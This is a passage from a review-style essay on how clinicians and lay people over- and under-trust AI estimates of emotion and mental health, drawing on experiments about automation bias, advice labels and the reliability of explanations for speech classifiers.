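The novices may have been right to defer to the software. Northeastern University puts its accuracy at about 90% compared with a human expert, and a trainee's impression of their own empathy could easily be less accurate than that. Deferring would be worrying if a trainee remembered a client opening up after a well-judged silence, saw a low empathy score, and decided that the silence was a mistake.

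### Sad faces

Better evidence on wrong estimates of emotion comes from a study of faces. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people 12 faces at once for half a second and asked whether, on average, they were more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the displays were more sad, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers exaggerated the bias, answering "more sad" 65% of the time.

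New participants judged displays themselves, saw the network's answer and could then change their own answers. They switched in 33% of disagreements. In a separate test, people who had no partner changed only 4% of their answers.

The network's bias toward "more sad" also spread to participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that display. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% at the start to 61.4% in the last of six blocks with the AI.

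This case is hard to classify under any definition of overtrust. The network was right 66% of the time, and the people who had trained it were right 63% of the time. If a participant was about as accurate as its trainers, and the network's mistakes were unrelated to the participant's, the network would have been right in about 53% of their disagreements. It was therefore sensible for participants to switch to the network's answer in some of them. Yet they ended up with a bias that they didn't have at the start.

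In a second experiment, participants estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right. One algorithm's estimates were too high by about 25 points on average, and people's own estimates rose by about two points. Another algorithm made errors that were just as large but in random directions, and it produced no detectable bias in people's estimates. People therefore seem to pick up consistent errors more than random ones. Voice software can also make consistent errors. Kintsugi's tool, for instance, missed a larger share of high scorers among men than among women. A clinician who used it for a year might start to underestimate depression when listening to men, though nobody has tested this.

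The participants misjudged how much the algorithms had affected them. They said an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured effects were equally large. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (2022) describes a similar effect, in which people who were shown biased AI emotion estimates shifted their impressions of others towards those estimates without noticing.

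A rater listening to a voice has more information than someone who sees 12 faces for half a second, and can usually replay the recording. The size of the effect may therefore be quite different for speech.

### Prescriptions and crisis calls

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants based on short written descriptions of patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation, eight with a good one and four with a bad one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and presented each as the output of a different model, so that the clinicians could not work out how reliable "the AI" was.

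Five specialists had rated every drug for every patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0).

| Recommendation | Average score | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 3.67 |
| Good | 0.384 | 3.65 |
| Bad | 0.299 | 3.62 |

Bad recommendations lowered the score by 0.058. Good ones raised it by 0.027, which was not statistically significant. There were twice as many good recommendations as bad ones, so the gains and losses cancelled out almost exactly. Clinicians' confidence hardly changed, so they could not have used it as a warning.

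Some of the bad recommendations contradicted information the clinicians could see. In one case, the top suggestion was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure, even though the patient description on the same screen mentioned hypertensive heart disease. Without any recommendation, the average clinician still scored below what the specialists considered a fair choice, which suggests some caution about the reference standard. Some of the errors counted here may be ordinary disagreement between psychiatrists.

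Emergency decisions leave less opportunity to correct a mistake. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, and deliberately trained one version of the AI to recommend calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

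Without advice, the participants showed no detectable bias. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. For the other participants, the odds were 1.55 and 1.72 times as high.

The wording of the advice made a large difference. Participants who saw only a flag for risk of violence, instead of a recommendation to call the police, showed no significant racial or religious bias. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, while a flag from the same software had no clear effect (odds ratio 0.87, confidence interval 0.57 to 1.33). Clinicians did respond to flags from the unbiased version, so they weren't just ignoring flags. The lesson for voice software is to avoid messages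 such as "refer to crisis team" when it has measured only pauses and pitch.

### Why people follow bad advice

Researchers often attribute overtrust to people's doubts about their own judgement, but doubt can't be the whole explanation, because people also follow wrong advice on tasks they can do well. One rater in the anxiety study wrote that they relied heavily on the software when unsure, and someone who can't hear whether a voice is anxious has little else to rely on. None of the speech experiments tested the role of doubt by recording raters' confidence before they saw the estimate.

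Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed overtrust in a task unrelated to emotion. Participants looked at images of fictional tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, and had to say which colour was more common. The AI was right about five of the six mixtures and always wrong about the sixth. In the second of three experiments, unaided participants misjudged that mixture 6% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answers misjudged it 35% of the time, although the researchers had taught them the rule and they could see the cells. In the assisted group, 58% said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

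The number on the screen may also seem more objective than a colleague's opinion. Glickman and Sharot tested a version of this idea by changing the label on the advice. Some participants believed the network's answers came from another person, and others believed a person's answers came from the network.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
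| AI | AI | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 17% |
| People | AI | 32% |
| People | Another person | 11% |

Calling the source an AI doubled or nearly tripled the rate of switching. This is the clearest test of any proposed cause, but it tested the AI label and not the effect of a numerical score, since participants saw "more sad" or "more happy". An experiment that compared "anxiety: 73" with "sounds fairly anxious" might give a different result.

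Workload is another plausible cause, since checking an estimate takes time. *The humanitarian AI paradox* (2026) warns that automation bias may increase among humanitarian mental health workers who are short of time or have no specialist training. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people deciding whether photographs of faces showed the same person relied more on automation when they were under time pressure. It also cites an earlier experiment in which people followed on-screen labels even after being told to ignore them. A counsellor with sixty voice messages to get through seems likely to behave the same way, but the evidence so far comes from passport-style checks.

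Nearly all these experiments lack feedback, so it is hard to say how much its absence contributes to overtrust. Feedback may also be less useful than it sounds. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which practising physicians decided how much of an effective drug to give. They gave more to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, and then judged the drug more effective in those patients. These patients presumably recovered more often because they received more of the drug, which would have made the classification look right. A clinic could make the same mistake if it offered extra sessions to everyone with a high voice score and then took their improvement as proof that the scores were accurate.

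Early good experience with an AI is the cause of overtrust that researchers assume most often and test least. Vicente and Matute kept misleading images out of the first ten trials of their first experiment to give participants time to trust the AI. In the later experiments, people made more mistakes in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, perhaps because they had grown used to following the advice or because they were tired. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group that saw the AI's mistakes from the start. Exposure doesn't always build trust. In the deception experiment, trust fell as people kept using software that was often wrong.

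### Does expertise protect?

The best-known evidence comes from a breast-screening experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
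|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right. Even the most experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the radiologists would have rated these 12 on their own. Some of the drop in accuracy may be because these mammograms were harder.

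*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's result. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so a larger study might find that the AI's errors influence very experienced readers too.

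Mental health professionals seem less well protected. In the crisis-call experiment, the software's bias influenced clinicians about as much as everyone else. Bad antidepressant recommendations also misled clinicians as a group, and nearly nine in ten of that group were psychiatrists. One possible reason is that the radiologists were experts in the exact task, whereas few clinicians have practice in judging violence from a call summary. If so, someone who has spent years rating recordings and checking the results would be best protected against a wrong voice score, and a psychiatrist with twenty years in a clinic might do little better than a trainee. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving experienced raters and clinicians speech recordings with wrong estimates.

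Knowing about AI is a different sort of expertise, and the evidence on whether it helps is discouraging. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, and those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose it 5% of the time. But clinicians who were more familiar with it also tended to score lower and be more confident. The self-described experts followed fewer recommendations of every kind, not only the bad ones. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Without an untrained group for comparison, such a result can show that training isn't enough, but not whether it helps.

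### When the software is switched off

Vicente and Matute were mainly interested in what happened after the AI was removed. In their second experiment, the participants it had assisted continued without it for 25 more images. Their error rate on the misleading mixture fell from 35% to 18%, but the rate was only 5% among people who had never seen the AI's answers.

In the third experiment, the rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had told participants that the AI was turned off, and 81% of participants said they had noticed it making mistakes. The bias also carried over to new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. On average, people who had started with the AI put 3.7 out of five of these images in the category its errors favoured, compared with 2.7 for those who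 had started alone.

Starting without help did not protect people either. Another group in the same experiment first judged 40 images alone and misjudged the difficult mixture 7% of the time. Their error rate on that mixture rose to 37% once the AI's answers appeared.

Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have needed time to get back into the habit of looking carefully, or may have learned a new rule from the AI's answers. The spread to new images fits the second explanation better. Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but the unaided phase came straight after the assisted one, so the study shows only that the bias lasts for some minutes. Glickman and Sharot say they don't know how long the effect they found would last.

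Using AI over longer periods may also weaken people's own skills. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced it for routine use, and in 22.4% afterwards. A loss of skill would be a different problem from adopting the AI's bias, and comparing two periods can't rule out other explanations for the drop, such as different patients.

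If raters absorb a voice tool's errors, the two-step workflow becomes less reliable the longer they use it, because their first judgements are no longer independent of the software. A rater who has learned over six months that the software scores brisk talkers as healthy may write "not depressed" for one before the estimate appears. The software's estimate then matches, so the record appears to show two independent opinions, and the rater's measured over-reliance goes down. A clinic could check for this by having staff rate a few recordings with known diagnoses before it introduces the software, and similar ones every few months afterwards with the software off.

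Some evidence suggests that a simple warning helps. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) repeated the tissue task with 175 students and found that students warned about the AI's errors acquired less of its bias.

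## Undertrust: discounting an estimate that is right

Warning people that software makes mistakes may stop them from following its wrong estimates, but it could also lead them to discount the right ones. Whether discounting a right estimate is undertrust depends, as with overtrust, on what the person knew at the time.

Suppose a therapist puts the chance that a client is relapsing into depression at 20%, and the software then flags the client's voice. If it detects relapses as accurately as Kintsugi's software detects high questionnaire scores, the flag should raise the therapist's estimate to about 41%. A therapist who stays at 20% has undertrusted the flag. Now suppose the client has a cold, and colds double the share of people flagged among those who aren't relapsing. The estimate should then rise only to about 25%, so a therapist who barely changes it has made little or no mistake. Both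 judgments hold whether or not the client turns out to be relapsing.

A clinic whose patients mostly speak Polish can reasonably refuse a model trained on American English, because nobody knows how often the model's flags would be right for those patients. Refusing is not an error even if the model would have worked, though it might be worth testing. Refusing becomes undertrust if somebody has tested the model on similar patients with good results and the clinic still gives its estimates no weight.

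A clinic can also turn down software without doubting its accuracy, perhaps because it already gives every patient a PHQ-9 and has better uses for the money. A hospital that does buy the software may find that its staff ignore every flag. Researchers have mostly asked clinicians whether they would use a tool, which doesn't reliably predict how they would treat a correct estimate. The undertrust scores in the anxiety experiments are too unreliable to help, so the better evidence comes from other tasks.

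### The same advice with a different label

Researchers can isolate distrust of AI by giving everyone the same advice and changing only who supposedly wrote it. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, did this with 83 Canadian psychiatrists, 48 of them still in training. The task used text, not speech. The psychiatrists read notes on four visits by a fictional patient with depression and social anxiety. After each note, they saw a summary of it and a treatment recommendation, and rated both from 1 to 5 on questions such as how useful the summary was. About half believed that AI had written the summaries and recommendations, and the rest believed that the patient's own psychiatrist had.

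The researchers made half of the summaries and half of the recommendations wrong. At the second visit, for example, the recommendation was to reduce the dose of a drug that was working. At the third, the summary left out the drug's side effects.

| Item | Average rating, "psychiatrist" | Average rating, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 3.48 | 3.07 |
| Correct recommendations | 3.61 | 3.13 |
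| Incorrect recommendations | 1.86 | 1.75 |

The AI label lowered ratings of summaries by about 0.4 points, regardless of their quality. The gap was large when psychiatrists rated how useful a summary was or how confident they would feel using it. It was smaller for accuracy and not statistically significant for whether the summary included the important information. Both are hard to judge without going back to the full note. Maslej and colleagues suggest that people rely on a general impression of AI when nothing makes them check. This is plausible but rests on exploratory comparisons.

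The AI label lowered ratings of correct recommendations by nearly half a point and had no detectable effect on ratings of incorrect ones. This looks like undertrust, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. The difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.079). Incorrect recommendations also scored below 2 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so the label had little room to lower them further. The content affected psychiatrists' ratings much more than the label did, with correct recommendations rated 1.57 points higher than incorrect ones on average.

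The comparison also favoured the human, because Jane's own psychiatrist would have met her and might know things that were not in the notes. Preferring the psychiatrist's recommendation is therefore partly warranted. A comparison with a psychiatrist who had only read the notes would have been fairer.

None of this shows what the participants would have done, because they never chose a treatment. Someone who rates a recommendation 3 when it comes from AI and 4 from a colleague might prescribe the same drug either way. Low ratings don't guarantee rejection either. In Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant experiment, clinicians rated bad recommendations as slightly less helpful than good ones (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5), yet they still chose worse drugs after seeing the bad ones.

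Labels have a similar effect on ratings of general medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical advice as less reliable and less empathic when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "human". The effect on reliability was small. A randomly chosen rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about 58% of the time. Advice labelled "human + AI" was rated no higher than advice labelled "AI", so telling patients that a doctor has checked their voice score may not reassure them much.

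### What clinicians say they would accept

In the attitude study closest to voice software, Kleine and colleagues showed psychology students and trainee therapists a voice-based mood score. On five-point scales, participants averaged 3.0 for trust in the tool and 2.4 for intention to use it. They rated its ease of use at 3.9, so difficulty does not explain their reluctance. Their average intention to use another tool, which gave therapists feedback on their technique, was somewhat higher at 2.9, perhaps because a mistake there would matter less to a patient.

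Trust and intention to use the voice tool had a correlation of 0.72, but the link disappeared once the model included perceived usefulness and whether participants expected people important to them to favour the tool. This isn't strong evidence that trust is irrelevant, because trust and those two measures were so closely correlated (0.71 to 0.77) that the model could hardly separate their effects. The answers don't show undertrust either, because participants couldn't find out how often the scores were right.

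Clinicians are divided on AI support for assessing depression. *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment* (Navandi, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 585 people who assess or treat depression, or used to, mainly psychologists and nurses in Britain, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands. The survey covered AI support in general, not speech analysis. Of the respondents, 43% were probably or definitely interested, 33% were not, and 24% didn't know or felt they knew too little to say. The last group is too large to count as either trusting or distrusting.

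Most respondents (80%) said they used their own clinical judgement to combine the information they collected, and these clinicians thought they were more accurate than AI alone. Navandi and colleagues say that this contradicts decades of research in which statistical methods matched or outperformed expert judgement. However, they did not measure anyone's accuracy, and the advantage of statistical methods is modest and averaged over many kinds of prediction. A good clinician may well be right to prefer an hour's interview to a thirty-second voice recording.

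Counsellors whose recorded sessions were scored by software in 2018, however, expressed a high degree of trust in it, according to Northeastern University. Hirsch attributed this partly to favourable news coverage of AI.

Interviews tell us more about the reasons for such answers. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for a Danish online clinic, as each tried software that recommends one of four treatments. The software uses questionnaire answers and personal details, not speech. The psychologists would let it send clear cases straight to an interview, but they objected to letting it reject applicants or make diagnoses. They wanted it to consider suicide risk, and also what applicants had written in their own words, which it never received. One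 pointed out that an applicant's scores can look like a clear case of depression when the text shows that the clinic should reject the application.

These are good reasons for limited trust. The psychologists were not hostile to AI, and four of the five already used generative AI in their private lives. The psychologists also said they would want evidence of the model's validity before relying on it in practice, and the interviewers had not given them any.

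Some objections have nothing to do with accuracy. Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026), in *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, interviewed 18 American psychotherapists about tools such as ChatGPT, not tools that estimate emotion from a voice. The therapists were happy to use these tools for worksheets and brainstorming, where they could easily correct a mistake, but not for working out what was wrong with a client. One trusted a note-taking product because it let therapists delete session transcripts, and would stop trusting it if the company removed that option. A company that stores clients' voices would probably meet the same objection, however accurate its estimates were.

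Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, identified a less defensible reason for distrust. They interviewed 20 clinicians, 20 developers, 20 adolescents and 20 caregivers about tools that infer a patient's state from phones and wearable sensors. Voice was one of several signals, so the study is only partly about speech. Some interviewees said they would trust an output if it matched what they already believed or felt. Rai and colleagues call such agreement a dominant factor, but their counts do not show this as clearly. Of the 80 people, 17 mentioned a match with their own beliefs and experiences, 22 mentioned a match with other sources they trusted, and 19 mentioned evidence of accuracy and validation.

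One of the Danish psychologists described the same habit, admitting that they trusted the software more because it agreed with them, and then wondering whether both might be wrong. This habit produces undertrust in the cases where the software could help. In the earlier example of 100 recordings, the software could correct the rater on only 25, and on all 25 its estimate differed from the rater's first judgement. A rater who trusted only matching estimates would reject all 25 corrections and finish with the 60 right answers they started with.

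### Is distrust the main barrier?

Kelly and colleagues begin from the common view that lack of trust is a key barrier to using AI in mental health care. On this view, distrust leaves patients undiagnosed. The clinic in the earlier example can question only 305 of its 1,000 patients, and if it refused the software, it would leave about 40 more people with depression unquestioned.

*Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* includes a similar argument about software that recommends antidepressants. Only 22–40% of patients benefit from their antidepressants, so waiting for better evidence also has a downside, and a clinician can always consult the software and reject its advice. Navandi and colleagues quote a harsher version from the psychologists Grove and Meehl, who wrote that using the less accurate of two methods "is not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical".

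Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment did not manage to discard bad advice without ill effect, so the assumption that clinicians can do this is the argument's weak point. Getting more clinicians to use a tool helps patients only if those clinicians follow its right estimates more often than its wrong ones.

Others attribute low adoption to limits in the tools or the health system. Kleine and colleagues note that such software often never reaches clinicians because the health system or the organisation isn't ready for it. Navandi and colleagues suggest that clinicians lack models that are validated, easy to use and compliant with regulations. Their explanation fits voice software, which researchers have rarely tested in working clinics. Kintsugi closed before most doctors had the chance to decide whether to trust its product.

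Navandi and colleagues also randomly gave clinicians one of three descriptions of AI support before asking how interested they were in it. One description didn't mention accuracy, one told them to assume that the AI was highly accurate, and one included real data. Interest did not differ detectably between the groups. If doubts about accuracy were the main obstacle, clinicians told to assume high accuracy should have been more interested. However, because of a fault in the survey tool, the researchers knew which description a clinician had seen for only 359 of the 585. A few lines in an online survey also may not change anyone's mind.

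The spread of chatbots among therapists is some evidence against a general distrust of AI. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) surveyed therapists and other professionals in several countries for *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*. According to ICT&health's *Half of psychotherapists use chatbots not built for therapy* (2026), 54.6% of the 766 respondents already used generative AI in their practice, mostly ChatGPT. An online survey on this subject may attract people who use the technology, and Kuang and colleagues cite another survey in which 71% of practitioners had not brought AI tools into routine care. Even so, many therapists don't distrust AI enough to avoid it.

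The same figure counts against thin validation as the explanation for low adoption, since these therapists adopted chatbots that nobody had built for therapy. They seem willing to use an unvalidated tool if it saves time on work they can check. A voice score often adds work instead, because it gives the clinician another result to follow up, based on features such as jitter that nobody can check by ear. Poor fit with clinicians' work therefore looks like a better explanation than distrust or thin validation. Thin validation is still the best reason for a clinic to refuse voice software, even if most clinicians would give a different one.

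### Sceptical ratings and compliant decisions

Clinicians often rate AI poorly, yet in experiments they follow its wrong advice. Part of this mismatch could come from comparing different people doing different tasks, so studies that measured attitudes and decisions together are the most useful.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

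The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, while the other doctors showed no clear preference. The label had no detectable effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group. Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate under both labels, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with it. The radiologists' low opinion of AI advice evidently did not keep them from being misled when it was wrong.

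Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a decision, or that the ratings did not reflect what the doctors really thought. The doctors also read the advice before making their own diagnosis, so it may have directed their attention to signs that supported it, even if they thought poorly of its source.

A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave doctors only correct advice. This time the AI label hardly affected the ratings, and doctors were more accurate overall when they believed the advice came from an AI. The researchers suspect that doctors in the first experiment rated the AI's advice lower because they had seen it make mistakes, which people forgive less readily in a machine than in a colleague. If so, a counsellor who notices one absurd voice score might trust all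 later scores less, including correct ones.

People's attitudes toward AI sometimes affect their decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers eleven studies that measured people's attitudes before they used an AI. In at least some of these, people with negative attitudes agreed with the AI's recommendations less often. None of the eleven tested whether attitudes affected how well people performed, so the lower agreement could reflect either undertrust or good judgement.

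An opinion about AI in general is also different from a decision about one patient. A counsellor filling in a survey may be thinking about privacy, job losses and the worst mistakes they have read about. With a distressed caller on the line and a flag on the screen, the same counsellor has to decide what to ask next, and can easily ignore the flag only if they already have a firm view of the caller.

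People can also rate advice as helpful and still not follow it. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who knew more about machine learning rated the recommendations as more helpful (a correlation of 0.32), but the self-described experts were the least likely to follow them. A manager who used a satisfaction survey to identify which staff relied on the software might therefore pick the wrong people.

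That experiment also shows the clearest sign of undertrust in these studies. Every correct recommendation was for a drug that the specialists rated a best choice, so a clinician who always followed these recommendations would have scored 1, the maximum, on those cases. Correct recommendations raised clinicians' average score by only 4% of the distance from their unaided average to 1, whereas bad recommendations, which scored 0 if followed, lowered it by 16% of the distance to 0.

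Much of the clinicians' caution towards the good advice was warranted because, as far as they knew, each recommendation came from a different model with no track record. If they had known that the top recommendation was a best choice two times out of three, while their own choices averaged 0.357, using it so little would have been undertrust.

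## Explanations of what the software heard

The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment had no track record by which to judge a recommendation. Someone in that position may still be able to judge an estimate by the reasons given for it. If a voice score is high because of long pauses, a therapist who remembers that the client paused to look for a prescription during the call can discount the score.

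The argument for adding explanations to an estimate appears to need four premises:

1. The explanation reflects how the software made the estimate.
2. The listener understands the explanation.
3. The explanation looks different when the estimate is wrong, so it exposes the error.
4. The listener acts on what it exposes.

All four premises must hold for an explanation to prevent a mistake. If each held for 80% of wrong estimates, and the failures were unrelated, explanations would prevent only about 41% of the resulting mistakes ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$).

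Sound makes all of this harder, because a screen can't show it directly. Software usually draws it as a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the voice has at each frequency over time. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) points out that tracing a patch of a spectrogram back to a tremor on one syllable is much harder than seeing a tumour on an X-ray.

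### Four ways to explain one sentence

Suppose an actor says "Kids are talking by the door" and the software estimates "sad".

Feature importance divides the credit for an estimate among measured properties of the voice. A popular method called SHAP does this by adding the properties one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the score. Say the average sadness score is 30 out of 100, and a speaker's score would be 50 with only the pauses known, 40 with only the pitch known, and 70 with both. The pauses add 20 points if they come first and 30 if they come second, so SHAP credits them with 25 and pitch with the other 15. *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care* (Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues, 2026) applies SHAP to models of depression, anxiety and stress. It also uses LIME, which alters the input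 many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes. The listener typically sees a bar for each property, with no indication of which pause mattered.

A highlighted time span does show where in the sentence the evidence was. Most researchers colour the spectrogram, but Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, put a coloured bar under the words. They also toned down moments that matter for every emotion. In simplified form, the highlight for "sad rather than happy" is

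$$\text{highlight} = s_{\text{sad}} \times (1 - s_{\text{happy}}),$$

where $s$ is the importance of a moment to each emotion, from 0 to 1. If "talking" has an importance of 0.9 for sad and 0.8 for happy, its highlight is only 0.18. If "door" has 0.6 and 0.1, its highlight is 0.54, so "door" looks darker even though "talking" mattered more to the sad score.

In a comparison recording, the same actor says the same words in another emotion, such as happiness. Zhang and Lim first tried to generate these recordings from the original clip, a method that would have worked for any speaker. But a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 31% of the synthetic clips, so they used real recordings of the actors instead.

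Verbal cues describe the difference between two recordings. Zhang and Lim's system measures shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and pauses in both, and labels each measure "lower", "similar" or "higher". Compared with a happy recording of the same sentence, a typical sad one is quieter, less shrill and lower in pitch, with a narrower pitch range and more pauses. The system labeled 72% of these comparisons correctly. The written reasons that audio language models generate also include such cues.

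### Do the reasons match the estimate?

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained the same network nine times on each of several tasks, changing only the random starting point. The tasks were to identify the speaker, the speaker's gender or the meaning of a spoken command. All nine versions were at least 99% accurate on average and nearly always agreed. The researchers then used four standard methods to find the most important 20% of each recording.

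Two random selections of that size would overlap by 20%. On most tasks, even the most consistent method produced selections that overlapped by no more than half, and LIME often did little better than chance. Agreement was acceptable only when whole words were altered and the task depended on particular words, as with spoken commands. The researchers did not test emotion, but a sad tone, like a speaker's identity, spreads over a whole sentence, so highlights for emotion probably have the same problem.

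A clinician would have little use for a highlight that changes from "talking" to "door" after a software update while the estimate stays the same. This would be true even if all the highlights were correct, which is possible because the nine networks may have used different parts of the recordings.

A model's written reasons can leave out the cue that changed its judgement. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six models that judge the quality of speech, not its emotion. They made copies of recordings that differed only in volume. All five models that could compare two clips tended to prefer the copy that was 6 decibels louder, with an average preference of 0.58 (0.5 would mean no preference). Human listeners did too, but the written reasons from one of these models never used a word for loudness. When the researchers varied the speaker's emotion, the models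 rarely named it and mostly wrote about "naturalness" or "prosody". The researchers checked the reasons by counting words, so "prosody" may sometimes have referred to the change in emotion, but a reader couldn't tell when it did.

An emotion estimate can depend on the words even when the explanation doesn't mention them. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) found that audio language models relied heavily on the wording and tended to answer "neutral" whatever the tone. If such a model said our sentence about children talking by a door was neutral "because the pitch is steady", the real reason could be its neutral subject.

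An explanation that matches the recording may still not be the reason for the model's answer. *EmotionThinker* (2026) describes a model that explains emotions in words, and a test that compares those explanations with labels for the recording's pitch, energy and speed. A model could pass this test by correctly describing a low voice while basing its answer on something else.

The additive model in the anxiety experiments meets the first premise exactly, yet its estimates agreed only weakly with the expert's ratings.

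### Understanding a cue

Clinicians can at least partly understand most features that researchers use. Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026) reviewed 68 studies in *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* and sorted the features into three groups. Clinicians can hear and describe the first group, which includes pauses and speaking rate. The second, which includes jitter and shimmer, must be measured by computer but corresponds to a recognisable quality of voice. The third is purely mathematical. The main finding was based on the first group in 29 studies, the second in 26 and the third in 13. Uy and colleagues warn that a feature can be easy to understand and still be a poor sign of illness. Only two of the studies tested their findings on an independent sample or another dataset.

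Knowing what jitter is also isn't enough to interpret it. Uy and colleagues found that jitter is often higher in depression, though results vary. The guide to vocal emotion used in *Beyond Saliency* (Nasr, Ren and Johnson, 2025) lists jitter as low in sadness and high in happiness, anger and fear. Lyberatos and colleagues found less jitter in stressed speakers than in unstressed ones. A clinician could therefore take a bar labelled "jitter" as support for almost any explanation they already had in mind.

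Even familiar cues can be hard to judge by ear. Zhang and Lim asked people to compare pairs of clips. The listeners were best at judging speaking rate and shrillness, and worst at judging pauses and pitch range. The clips lasted only about three seconds, so long silences in an interview should be easier to notice.

Highlighting caused more basic confusion. Fourteen people explained their reasoning as they used Zhang and Lim's system. One thought the colours showed the voice rising and falling, and another replayed the highlighted words and tried to work out the emotion from those alone.

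### Zhang and Lim's experiment

For their main experiment, Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who had finished the survey without playing any clips, leaving 161. They randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, with about 32 people in each. One group received no explanations, and the other four received different combinations of highlighting, comparison recordings and verbal cues.

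Participants heard actors speak neutral sentences in eight emotional states, including "neutral" and "calm". They began with eight practice clips. They labelled each clip on their own, labelled it again with any explanation provided, and then saw the correct answer. On their own, they were right 49.9% of the time on average, while guessing would give 12.5%. Accuracy varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 18.3 percentage points.

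They then labelled 16 more clips without being told the answers. For each clip, they divided 100 points among the emotions, for example 70 for sad, 20 for calm and 10 for neutral. The main measure of decision quality was the number of points they gave the correct emotion. Zhang and Lim were making many comparisons, so they counted a result as significant only if p was below .005, a tenth of the usual threshold.

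| Explanation | Decisions, compared with no explanation | Perceived helpfulness, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | No detectable improvement | Higher, but not significantly (p = .0443) |
| Comparison recordings | Better, but not significantly (p = .0160) | Higher |
| Comparison recordings and cues | Better (p = .0007) | Higher |
| All three | No detectable improvement | Higher |

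Comparison recordings with verbal cues improved people's decisions, but the benefit disappeared when Zhang and Lim added highlighting. They suggest that three explanations at once confused or distracted people. Participants given all three also spent only about five seconds longer on each clip than those given no explanation (26 seconds against 21). That is hardly enough time to play other recordings and read six cues, so many probably skimmed.

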